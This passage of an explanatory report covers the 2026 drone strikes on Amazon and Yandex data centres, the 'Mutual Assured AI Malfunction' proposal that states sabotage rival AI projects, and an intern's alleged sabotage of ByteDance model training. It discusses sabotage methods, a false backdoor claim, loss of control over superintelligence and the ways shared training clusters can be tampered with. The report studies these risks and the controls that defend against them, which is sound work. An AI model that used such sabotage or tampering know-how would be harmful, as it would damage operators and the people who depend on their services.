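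Most customers avoided the loss because they left in time. Amazon had recommended moving out of Bahrain after the first damage there, and customers had about a month to do so before the region stopped working. A partial failure in a war zone is therefore also a warning that customers who wait for the repair may lose both the service and the means of copying data out.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

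Yandex runs search, maps, email, taxis, payments and an AI assistant, and its cloud service hosts other companies' websites. It has five data centres, according to a company statement in UA.News' *Yandex cannot specify a timeline for the restoration of its data centers*. On the night of 7 to 8 October, drones seriously damaged the Sasovo data centre, which stopped working. A strike on the morning of 9 October disabled part of the Kaluga site, and another on the night of 11 October shut down the Vladimir site. Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (2026) takes these details from Yandex, which said none of its employees were hurt. After the first strike, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres.

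According to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026), the Kremlin had already ordered the operators to prepare for drone attacks. Yandex also had about three days between the strikes on Sasovo and Vladimir in which to move data. A 100-gigabit-per-second line carries a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, in about 22 hours. Three days is plenty of time to move the weights of a large model but far too little to move everything a cloud company stores, so an operator has to decide beforehand which files to move first.

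Shops, banks and the Russian railways had trouble online because they depended on Yandex's machines. Drivers and couriers could not withdraw their earnings, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). A person familiar with the company's systems had told the Russian outlet The Bell that losing one site might not be critical, losing two would cause serious problems, and damage to three could endanger core services, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. The estimate was roughly right, though search, maps, email and taxis began to return within days.

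When a drone hit a data centre of the Russian technology company VK on 18 October, the company reported that its services stayed available as usual. VK's own statement is the only evidence for this, but it fits what happened on the first night in the UAE, when the loss of one site was manageable.

### Did the strikes damage the supercomputers?

Yandex used three supercomputers to train its AI models, all of them at sites that drones hit. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* places Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir.

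UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) summarises an investigation by T-invariant, an independent Russian-language science publication, which concluded that the damage would last for years. T-invariant reported that soot had entered the servers and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing ruined Nvidia A100 accelerators could take years because sanctions restrict what Russian companies can buy.

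On 26 October Yandex gave a very different account, saying that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. It planned to use them to train models again "once brought back online", so they were not yet working (quoted in The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026).

Neither account is conclusive. Yandex had direct access to the machines, but it also had investors and customers to reassure. T-invariant's experts could explain how a fire ruins electronics, but that does not establish how many servers this one ruined. UA.News, which relays their findings in English, is a Ukrainian outlet reporting on an enemy's losses. Perhaps smoke reached some server halls but not the supercomputers, in which case T-invariant described the process correctly but overestimated the damage.

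Evidence that the machines are running would be more convincing than another statement. If Yandex soon used them to train a large new model, the claim that cleaning takes half a year would look wrong. Months of idleness would count against Yandex's account, though a shortage of power or space at the new sites could also explain the delay.

The strikes did some harm whichever account is right. By Yandex's own account, the two machines from Sasovo had done no training for at least 18 days, and the one from Vladimir had done none for at least 15. Even an undamaged supercomputer cannot run without a building that has enough power and cooling. Packing and moving thousands of accelerators also risks damaging them.

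Other claims about the strikes went beyond the evidence. Charts showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling, and politicians suggested that Russian troll farms had gone quiet. Ilya Lozovsky, an editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, replied that the charts measured things like search-engine requests, not social-media bots. A search engine uses programs to read web pages, so this traffic should drop when its data centres fail.

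### How Yandex says it recovered

On 2 December Yandex described the recovery in a live broadcast, which Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) summarises. The company said its cloud division had opened a new availability zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, and had restored access to more than 97 per cent of cloud customers' data.

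The rest appears to be lost. In November Yandex Cloud said it could not restore the remaining 2.84 per cent because of damaged equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. TechRadar treats the figure as a share of the data affected by the strikes, while Tom's Hardware treats it as a share of customer data in general. Yandex has not said how many customers lost data, and the percentage does not show this, since a small firm that lost its only database would barely change it.

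Yandex partly blamed customers who had made no backups, and said that those who used its backup tools lost nothing. This is plausible, but it also suits a company that had sold backup as an option. Yandex has since switched backup on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can still turn it off. Its user agreement now also excludes liability for drone attacks, so customers might have no claim against Yandex and have more reason to keep a copy somewhere else.

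Yandex Disk, which stores people's photographs and files, did better. It kept copies of each file at different sites and could open a file as long as one copy was reachable. Engineers took several weeks to reassemble racks of drives and repair damaged fragments. The company said that 99.99 per cent of files were accessible, which means someone with 20,000 photographs would on average still be unable to open two. As of 30 November, it had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was permanently lost.

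The payments team restored access to money, transfers and purchases before working on credit products and transaction histories. Taxi drivers took orders by telephone and received the address in a text message. Yandex has since planned three ways of running the taxi service, depending on how much of its computing survives. In the most limited one, the company aims only to find a driver and pass on the order.

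### Distance, law and the order of recovery

The table compares how the two companies fared.

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between sites | Zones within 100 km of each other; other regions on other continents | The three damaged sites more than 200 km apart, in one country at war |
| Spare capacity | Scarce in the surviving zones, available abroad | Scarce; a new zone opened after 13 days |
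| Rules on where data may be | Some customers could not legally leave; the UAE made exceptions | Some firms considered moving to Kazakhstan |
| Restored first | Storage and databases that other services need | In the payments service, access to money |
| Scarce equipment | Gulf sites still awaiting replacement in September | Up to six months for new equipment; AI chips under sanctions |

Yandex's three damaged sites were separated by at least twice the maximum distance between Amazon's zones, but drones still reached them all. Distance protects a copy from a war only if the copy is out of the weapons' range or in a country that the attacker is unwilling to strike.

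Data-residency rules can forbid this, because they require some organisations, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, to keep data within their own country. Governments have good reasons for these rules, such as keeping medical records away from foreign courts and spies. Christian points out that after the strikes such customers could not legally restore their services abroad and had to wait for the local sites. According to Hindustan Times, the UAE let some organisations move data out while Amazon worked on its sites, but an exception granted after an attack may come too late for data that nobody has copied.

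A government can give permission in advance for data to be kept abroad. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of important state data in a Luxembourg data centre and retain legal control over them. Encrypting the copies also helps if the keys stay in the home country, but the keys must then be stored away from the original data so that one drone cannot destroy both.

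Russia chose to reserve capacity at home. A decree of 2 November requires commercial data-centre operators to set aside 10 per cent of their capacity for services on an official list, which the government wants to keep running through attacks and internet shutdowns. If a company had five sites of 100 machines each, with ten at each site in reserve, losing one site would displace the work of 90 machines and leave 40 spare machines to take it on. Losing three sites would displace the work of 270 machines and leave only 20 spare. Reserves at other companies would help, but only the few services on the official list could count on getting space.

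Amazon found places for its customers much more easily because it already had regions in Europe, Asia and the United States. This may also explain why its Gulf regions were still mostly offline after six months, while Yandex, despite sanctions, opened a new zone within two weeks. Most of Amazon's customers had somewhere else to go, so the company had less need to rebuild quickly within range of Iranian weapons.

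The two companies also described their priorities differently. AWS concentrated on its main storage service and its DynamoDB database because many other services could not recover without them. It looked for software changes that would restore both before the buildings were repaired. By 3 March customers could save new files and open them again, but many older files depended on damaged machines. The Yandex payments team ranked functions by how much people needed them. A recovery plan needs both methods, because engineers must know which service users need first and which of the systems it depends on they have to repair.

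The hypothetical ambulance operator from the earlier examples can tolerate 30 minutes without its model and days without training. Suppose that after losing its East site it must restore the login system, which takes 15 minutes, restore shared storage, which takes 40, and load the weights onto the machines at West, which takes 10. These steps take 65 minutes one after another, or 50 if two teams restore login and storage at the same time, which is still too long. If West keeps the weights on its own disks, it does not have to wait for the shared storage, and the model can return after 25 minutes.

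AI systems are harder to restore than ordinary websites because they depend on AI chips, and few operators keep a second supercomputer idle. The Insider cites a Russian industry source who expected new equipment to take up to six months, with AI chips presumably among the hardest items to find. An operator with no replacement machines can train a smaller model, slow its training schedule or rent capacity from a competitor. It should negotiate the rental before an attack, because afterwards many others will want the same machines.

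### Counting the attacks

The number of attacks on data centres in 2026 depends on what is counted. Amazon's total for March is two if only direct hits count, three with the damaged Bahrain facility, and four if the disruption of 23 March is also treated as an attack. In Russia, TechRadar reports that about five data centres belonging to Yandex, VK and the bank Sberbank were hit in October.

In total, drones reportedly damaged about eight data centres in two wars. This count excludes the Ukrainian data centres that Zelenskyy says Russia has attacked, as well as arson, cyberattacks and damage that operators did not disclose. It is therefore a minimum, and it cannot be used to estimate the risk to a data centre in a country at peace.

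### What an operator can do, and what only a state can do

In most countries a company may not shoot down a drone or jam its signals, because doing so can endanger other aircraft or disrupt other people's radio. The UAE faced more than 2,800 Iranian drones and missiles, according to Hindustan Times, and no data-centre operator could have defended itself alone against an attack of that size. The state has to provide air defence, along with intelligence about coming attacks and the diplomacy that might prevent them. It is disputed whether states can deter attacks on AI systems by threatening to attack the other side's AI systems in return.

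Operators can strengthen roofs, put screens around outdoor equipment and build fire walls between halls, which may limit the loss from a hit to one room instead of a whole building. Some Russian operators began buying protection for outdoor equipment after the October strikes, and they expect customers to pay for it. UAE officials have considered putting data centres underground and placing air defences nearby. Burying a site protects it against many weapons but greatly increases the cost, and the site still needs power, cooling and network links that reach the surface.

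Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity. At that rate, the complex that the UAE announced in 2025, which is meant to reach five gigawatts, would cost at least $250 billion. Splitting it into five separate sites would limit the loss from one successful strike to about $50 billion, but long links between sites slow training. Splitting is easier for serving a finished model, because each request needs only a small group of machines.

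Most operators will get more protection from a distant backup than from thicker concrete. A full second system, ready to take over at any moment, can double the cost of a service. A stored copy in another country costs much less. As long as no intruder can delete it, the copy prevents the kind of permanent data loss Amazon announced in September, although it won't prevent an outage.

The operator should also decide in peacetime what would trigger an evacuation, such as an official warning or a strike on any data centre in the country. Staff should then send the newest checkpoint abroad, start the rented machines and move out everyone not needed on site, even if their own building is untouched. Amazon's Bahrain region kept working for a month after the first damage, but after that customers had no way to get their data out.

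## The proposal that states deter one another by sabotaging AI projects

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper describes a future situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would expect its rivals to disable any AI project that could give it control over them, and this expectation would discourage all of them from starting one. The project itself would be the reason for an attack, whereas Iran and Ukraine hit data centres in wars that had begun for other reasons.

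### Why a state might attack, and how

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to it could develop weapons faster than other states could counter them, and might even disable their nuclear forces. Other states could not rely on its promises of restraint, and even a peaceful developer would endanger them because it might lose control of the system.

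The main worry behind the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of work at the old pace. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that any country will get so far ahead. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025. A country that falls behind can also steal its rival's model weights.

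A state would start by spying on its rival's AI progress. It could then secretly degrade training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, strike data centres or power plants, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds killing leading researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high above the rival country, though he thinks China is much less likely to take the extreme steps than the mild ones.

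Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine. They recommend making these threats less dangerous through agreed limits, inspections and data centres built far from cities. A reader can accept the prediction and still think the recommendation is unwise.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic. He says nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their doctrine rests on pre-emption and say they drew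 the parallel mainly to explain the idea.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. The table compares four of them with the position of an AI project.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI project | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A missile launch | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold | Fully automated AI research is a usable threshold, and vague threats can also deter |
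| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to punish | A saboteur may stay hidden | Fear of sabotage deters whoever the saboteur is |
| Ability to hit back | Very likely to survive the first strike | Uncertain | States would act first, so they need no retaliation |
| A reliable result | Devastation is almost certain | The owner can rebuild or move the work | Even an uncertain threat forces the owner to spend on protection |

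These replies show that MAIM could work differently from nuclear deterrence. It would still work only if a rival could see the project and do it lasting damage, the rival's threat was believable, and any fighting stayed limited.

### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, explains why it is hard to spy on AI projects. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. They might also count the chips correctly but miss a new training method that needs fewer of them. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in two US administrations.

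Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its author's own view, argues that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know which project to threaten, but must make a believable threat to get them. It could threaten ordinary data centres or other property instead, but its rival would probably resist that as blackmail.

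Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. AI systems may take over research one task at a time, and no single step would seem worth a war. MIRI adds that a threshold at full automation leaves almost no time to respond. It would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily, but countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

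Hendrycks and Khoja expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a response. They also argue that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could prompt a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid with one. But anyone who attacks a power grid knows that it is a hostile act, while a company that trains a better programming model may not realize that it has crossed a vague line.

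They answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer if governments are already inclined to attack, because agreed limits and inspections would then prevent some mistakes. But if governments would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, the doctrine gives them a new reason to strike on weak evidence. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that governments would recognise the danger clearly enough to attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rival technology. Such preparation is likely, but we can't infer from it whether a president would approve an attack. Mazarr, writing after that exchange, sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden, decisive moment.

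### Doing damage that lasts

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a smaller set of targets. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, so an attacker might stop one training run by hitting a single campus. If the owner can continue the work elsewhere, the attacker would have to hit more of the targets RAND counted.

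Developers save checkpoints, so if a training run is sabotaged, they usually lose only the work done since the last good copy. Attacks on the hardware may also miss much of it. Even Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the accelerators in a 90-day training run and the rest carried on at full efficiency, the run would take about 101 days.

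MIRI also draws on exercises in which people played the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued more slowly. The essay's author had not seen sabotage stop AI development in any session. These were only a few games, and the damage sabotage does in a game depends partly on its organisers' assumptions.

An attacker could do more lasting harm by cutting off the supply of new chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do for months or years. Delaney mentions a cheaper method, which is to claim to have hidden a backdoor in the model. Even if the claim were false, the owner might hesitate to use the model for military work. Detailed records of who changed the weights and training code would help the owner disprove a false claim.

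A temporary delay may be enough for the attacker. If the leading country is six months ahead, a six-month delay removes its lead, provided the attacker's own work continues. But once the attacker catches up, the victim has the same reason to sabotage it. The two could then agree to slow down together, which is the doctrine's intended outcome, or they could keep attacking each other.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

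The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would not believe a Chinese threat to attack US data centres.

The RAND paper adds that the threat may fail even if the other side believes it. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys the project. Without a further penalty, a state with a one-in-ten chance of finishing has little to lose by trying, apart from the money. To deter that state, the rival would have to threaten something else it values. MIRI warns that this is much more likely to lead to war than sabotaging the project alone.

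Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Protecting a project takes money and time away from research. If sabotage is most likely in response to fully automated research, the state also has a reason to choose slower and safer methods. This argument supports the claim that MAIM could slow a race, but not the paper's stronger suggestion that no power would dare to seek a monopoly.

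Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it expects this, will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down if that happens. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole sequence occurs. These are one analyst's guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent.

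### Keeping the conflict limited

Gradual escalation should give both sides time to negotiate, but it could also frighten a government into skipping the early steps. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it fears the other is about to attack. The RAND authors warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force, which they described as ongoing. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at open war with Iran, and Iranian drones were hitting Amazon's data centres. The example no longer supports the hope that pre-emption stays limited, although one war with many causes cannot show that it always escalates.

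Other RAND work proposes making AI systems harder to disrupt instead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one state control over the others. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and disperse and protect their own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. Both plans depend on a country being able to survive its rival's progress. Spare data centres would help little if one breakthrough let a state disarm all the others.

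### What the 2026 strikes add

The drone attacks showed that states can hit large commercial data centres, including several in one campaign. They also weakened an objection that Wildeford and Delaney raised in 2025, when they described missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. Two governments have since attacked data centres from the air, and one of them, Ukraine, hit sites inside Russia, a nuclear power. But Ukraine had already been fighting Russia for years, whereas MAIM would require a state to consider such an attack in peacetime.

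The evidence on lasting damage is mixed. Amazon's Gulf sites stayed down for months, but many customers moved elsewhere, and the damage to Yandex's supercomputers is disputed. Neither case shows how quickly a leading American or Chinese laboratory could resume training after losing its largest campus.

The strikes provide almost no evidence about deterrence. Neither Iran nor Ukraine is known to have first demanded that its opponent stop an AI project or face attack. Zelenskyy described the first Yandex strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, which would make it retaliation rather than the pre-emption that MAIM calls for. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because a government that cancels a dangerous project may never say that it feared sabotage.

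### When a data centre is a lawful target

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines which objects armed forces may attack in war. A building is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but international lawyers generally regard this definition as customary law that binds all states.

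A data centre that runs an army's targeting software can pass both tests, while one that serves only banks and shops normally fails the first. The United States interprets the rule more broadly than most countries and includes some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort. Many cloud sites serve soldiers and civilians on the same machines. An attacker may be allowed to target a site that has a military customer, but must still consider the civilians who depend on that site.

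The proportionality rule in Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an army rents 5 per cent of a data centre that holds a hospital's only records, and the army can switch to another country within minutes. Destroying the building would barely hinder the army but could endanger patients for weeks. Lawyers disagree about how much of such indirect harm the attacker has to count, which matters a great deal for data centres because most people who depend on them are elsewhere.

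These tests apply to the strikes in the Gulf. An attacker who claimed that an Amazon site supported enemy forces would address only the first test, and would need evidence about that particular building. The attacker would also have to explain what advantage it expected if the military work could move elsewhere, and why that advantage justified the harm to people who used the region's banks and other services. Article 57 requires attackers to check their targets, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent a warning.

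MAIM faces a legal obstacle because it includes attacks in peacetime. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Some governments also claim a right to defend themselves against an imminent attack. Under present law, training a model is not an armed attack, and the fear that its owner may someday misuse it would not normally make an attack imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war and that norms will change as governments understand the danger.

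Even during a war, an unfinished model may contribute nothing to the fighting. The attacker could argue that the model's purpose, which covers intended future use, is military, but would need evidence of a military plan, since almost any advanced model might someday be useful to an army. Killing the model's researchers, which is on Delaney's list, would be even harder to justify. Civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and ordinary research is generally too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation.

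Operators can reduce the legal and human risks by keeping military work in separate buildings. Remote sites, which the MAIM proposal recommends, would put fewer nearby residents at risk, but distant patients and customers would still lose service if a site were attacked.

### The hardening dilemma

Better protection makes a site safer, but under MAIM it can also alarm a rival that relies on being able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

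A simple calculation shows when protecting a project might provoke an early attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the project will become dangerous. It rates the harm from a dangerous project at 100 and its own losses from attacking, including any retaliation, at 10. An attack today would have an 80 per cent chance of success. If the rival waits, it will learn whether the project is dangerous and attack only if it is, but by then the site may be better protected.

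| Chance that a later attack works | Expected cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 14 | 6 | Wait |
| 50 per cent | 14 | 12 | Wait |
| 30 per cent | 14 | 16 | Attack now |

Attacking now costs 10, plus 100 if the project is dangerous and the attack fails, which has a 4 per cent chance. In general, if *q* is the chance of danger, *L* the harm, *K* the cost of attacking, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the chances that an attack works now and later, the rival does better to attack now when

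*q*(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*L* > (1 − *q*)*K*.

The left side is the benefit of attacking before protection improves, and the right side is the loss from attacking a project that would have turned out harmless. With the numbers above, the rival attacks early if it expects its chance of success to fall by more than 40 percentage points.

The danger is greatest while the rival can see protection going up but can still get past it. If the site were already well protected, so that an attack today also had only a 30 per cent chance of working, the expected loss from attacking would be 24, and the rival would again do better to wait. An operator therefore has good reason to build protection in from the start, before the project looks threatening, instead of adding it visibly once training is under way.

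Reassurance can also reduce the incentive to attack. In the table's last row, if inspections lowered the suspected chance of danger from 20 to 10 per cent, attacking now would bring a loss of 12 and waiting a loss of only 8. This supports Mazarr's combination of stronger protection and mutual restraint, as long as the rival believes the inspectors. Real governments may also panic or misjudge every number in the calculation.

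Delaney shows how much the advice depends on the outcome people want. People who want MAIM to slow AI development have reason to oppose RAND's Security Level 5, because it would make spying and cyberattacks harder. Those who want the United States to race ahead have reason to harden data centres before China can attack them.

Leaving a system easy to sabotage is a poor way to reassure one government, because the same weakness helps criminals, insiders and every other state. Someone who breaks in could also steal the weights and start a competing project. Inspections can give a rival information without letting it delete anything, but a government that insists on the power to stop a project would still see strong protection as a threat.

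Few operators face this dilemma. No state has reason to fear the model that ranks ambulance calls in the earlier example, so its operator can protect the backups without alarming anyone. A company close to automating its own research does face the dilemma, and it should discuss major changes in protection with its government before a rival government notices the construction.

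## The ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training

An insider can stop a training run without a physical attack, because the employer has already given them access. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging a research team's model training. The intern, Tian Keyu, then a student at Peking University, admits that he interfered with another intern's programs. He and his former colleagues disagree about how long this went on and how much harm it did.

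### The company's claim and the court's ruling

The case first became public in October 2024 through rumours on Chinese social media that an intern had disrupted more than 8,000 accelerators and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars, according to Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. ByteDance replied that such claims were "seriously exaggerated", Mo and Goh reported for Reuters. According to TechNode, the company said the intern had disrupted one research project in its commercial technology team, but no official projects or other business.

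In an internal disciplinary notice on 5 November, ByteDance alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* that a Beijing court accepted the company's lawsuit on 25 November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

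The size of the claim is evidence against the rumour. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 8,000 idle throughout June and July would waste about $23 million, whereas $1.1 million would pay for only about 375 for the same period. A company suing for damages has good reason to include all its losses, although it may leave out those it cannot prove.

The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, about 6 per cent of the 8 million yuan it had claimed. It rejected the company's demand for an apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026. Bloomberg reported that Tian also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says instead that the 500,000 yuan is equal to his three years of wages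 plus some legal costs.

This was a civil ruling about a contract, not a criminal conviction. It supports the claim that Tian broke his obligations to ByteDance but does not settle the more serious allegations his former colleagues have since published.

### What each side says he did

Tian gave his version of events on a podcast in October 2026, shortly after news that he had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company. Former colleagues replied with a long statement, which several of them signed by name. TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares both accounts with ByteDance's notice.

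| | Tian | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | About five times in ten days | June and July | March to the end of July |
| What he did | Ran a program that stopped or stalled jobs | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Stopped jobs and altered the training software itself |
| Whom it affected | One other intern | A research project | Two projects, including a team's video generator |
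| Why | The other intern was stopping colleagues' programs, and their manager had not dealt with it | He was unhappy with how the team shared resources | His own project was short of accelerators |

Tian has an appeal pending and needs to reassure investors. His former colleagues say they lost months to the faults, and in their statement they urge investors to check his record. 凤凰网 found that two of the named witnesses were joint first authors on the video project, so they were well placed to know what happened to it, though some claims in the statement could still be wrong. ByteDance's notice, which the company wrote two years before the podcast, is closer to their account than to Tian's, but it does not mention anything before June. The original login records and altered files would be better evidence than another statement from either side.

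Even in Tian's own version, he committed sabotage on a small scale by deliberately stopping someone else's work without permission. He calls this "plain justice" and now admits it was wrong. He also says the other intern had administrator rights and so acted more openly than he did. If so, the other intern may have abused a real permission, but their manager should have dealt with that rather than Tian.

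### Why shared training clusters are vulnerable

A bank can restrict its payment computers to a short list of approved programs, but a similar list would stop most of the work on a research cluster, which is there to run newly written programs. Many people use the same machines, and they build on each other's code, data and saved models without checking every file. Some common formats for saved models can contain program code, so a researcher who loads a colleague's file may run hidden instructions with her own permissions.

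The machines in a training run constantly exchange results, so when one stops, the others usually have to wait or restart from the last checkpoint. Someone who can stop a program on one machine can therefore waste computing time on hundreds of others.

The largest clusters have hardware failures every day, which makes this hard to notice. But a project with 100 accelerators, eight to a machine, needs only 13 machines. If each machine fails once every three years on average, the project should see a hardware failure about once every twelve weeks, so repeated crashes in a small project should raise suspicion much sooner. Stuxnet's designers also exploited the difficulty of telling sabotage from ordinary faults.

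The former colleagues say that training for the video generator at first broke down every day or two, and later could barely run for two or three hours. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. When a run recovered, they could not tell whether they had found the cause or the fault had only stopped temporarily.

They also allege that Tian belonged to the group looking for the cause and attended its daily meetings. If this is true, he could have learned which explanations the group planned to test and changed his methods accordingly. Once engineers suspect a person, a few of them should investigate separately from the main repair team, using records that the rest of the team cannot change.

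### What the usual controls would have done

Operators have several standard ways to limit what insiders can do. How much each would have helped at ByteDance depends on whose account is right.

| Control | If Tian is right | If his former colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep research and production on separate systems | No help to the other intern | Protects services for customers, but not the two research projects |
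| Have a second person review changes to shared code | No effect on a program he ran himself | Catches changes in the team's code store, but not those made directly on a machine |
| Run only signed software | Little effect if he could run his own programs | Blocks or reveals changes to the installed training software |
| Let users stop only their own jobs and change only their own files | Prevents the interference | Prevents most of it |
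| Keep logs where users cannot alter them | Shows who stopped each job | Could link the first altered file to a login months earlier |
| Remove access promptly after discovery | Prevents a repeat | Prevents a repeat, but does not undo the earlier damage |

The fourth row is an example of least privilege, the defence that helps most under either account. The colleagues allege that Tian used administrator rights to replace shared software. Researchers often have such rights because they need to install new tools, and waiting for someone else to do it wastes time. An operator can instead give each job a temporary copy of the software, which the cluster deletes afterwards. The researcher can change that copy freely, but can't change what other people run.

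Signed software carries a digital signature, a value that the publisher computes from the file with a secret key. Changing even one character of the file makes the signature invalid. Signing works well for the basic training libraries, which few people need to change, but is impractical for experimental code that researchers rewrite every hour. The signature check has to run outside the researchers' control, since anyone with full administrator rights on a machine could otherwise switch it off.

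Logs help only if the person they might incriminate cannot delete or alter them, so each machine should send its records immediately to a separate system that its users cannot write to. According to the former colleagues, login records eventually pointed to Tian by showing that only he and the owner had logged in to a machine on which the team found altered code.

Software that enforces each person's share of the accelerators is a less obvious protection. In every version of the ByteDance story, people were competing for computing resources. Fixed quotas would have stopped one intern from taking another's share and given Tian less reason to intervene.

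### An old account and 89 terabytes

A criminal case in Beijing shows why access has to end when staff no longer need it. In the summer of 2024 a technology company was moving an engineer's department from one cluster to another. The department told staff three times that they would lose their right to use the old cluster, and the engineer acknowledged the message. A month later his old password still worked. He logged in, found no files from his own department, and used full administrator rights to delete another department's files.

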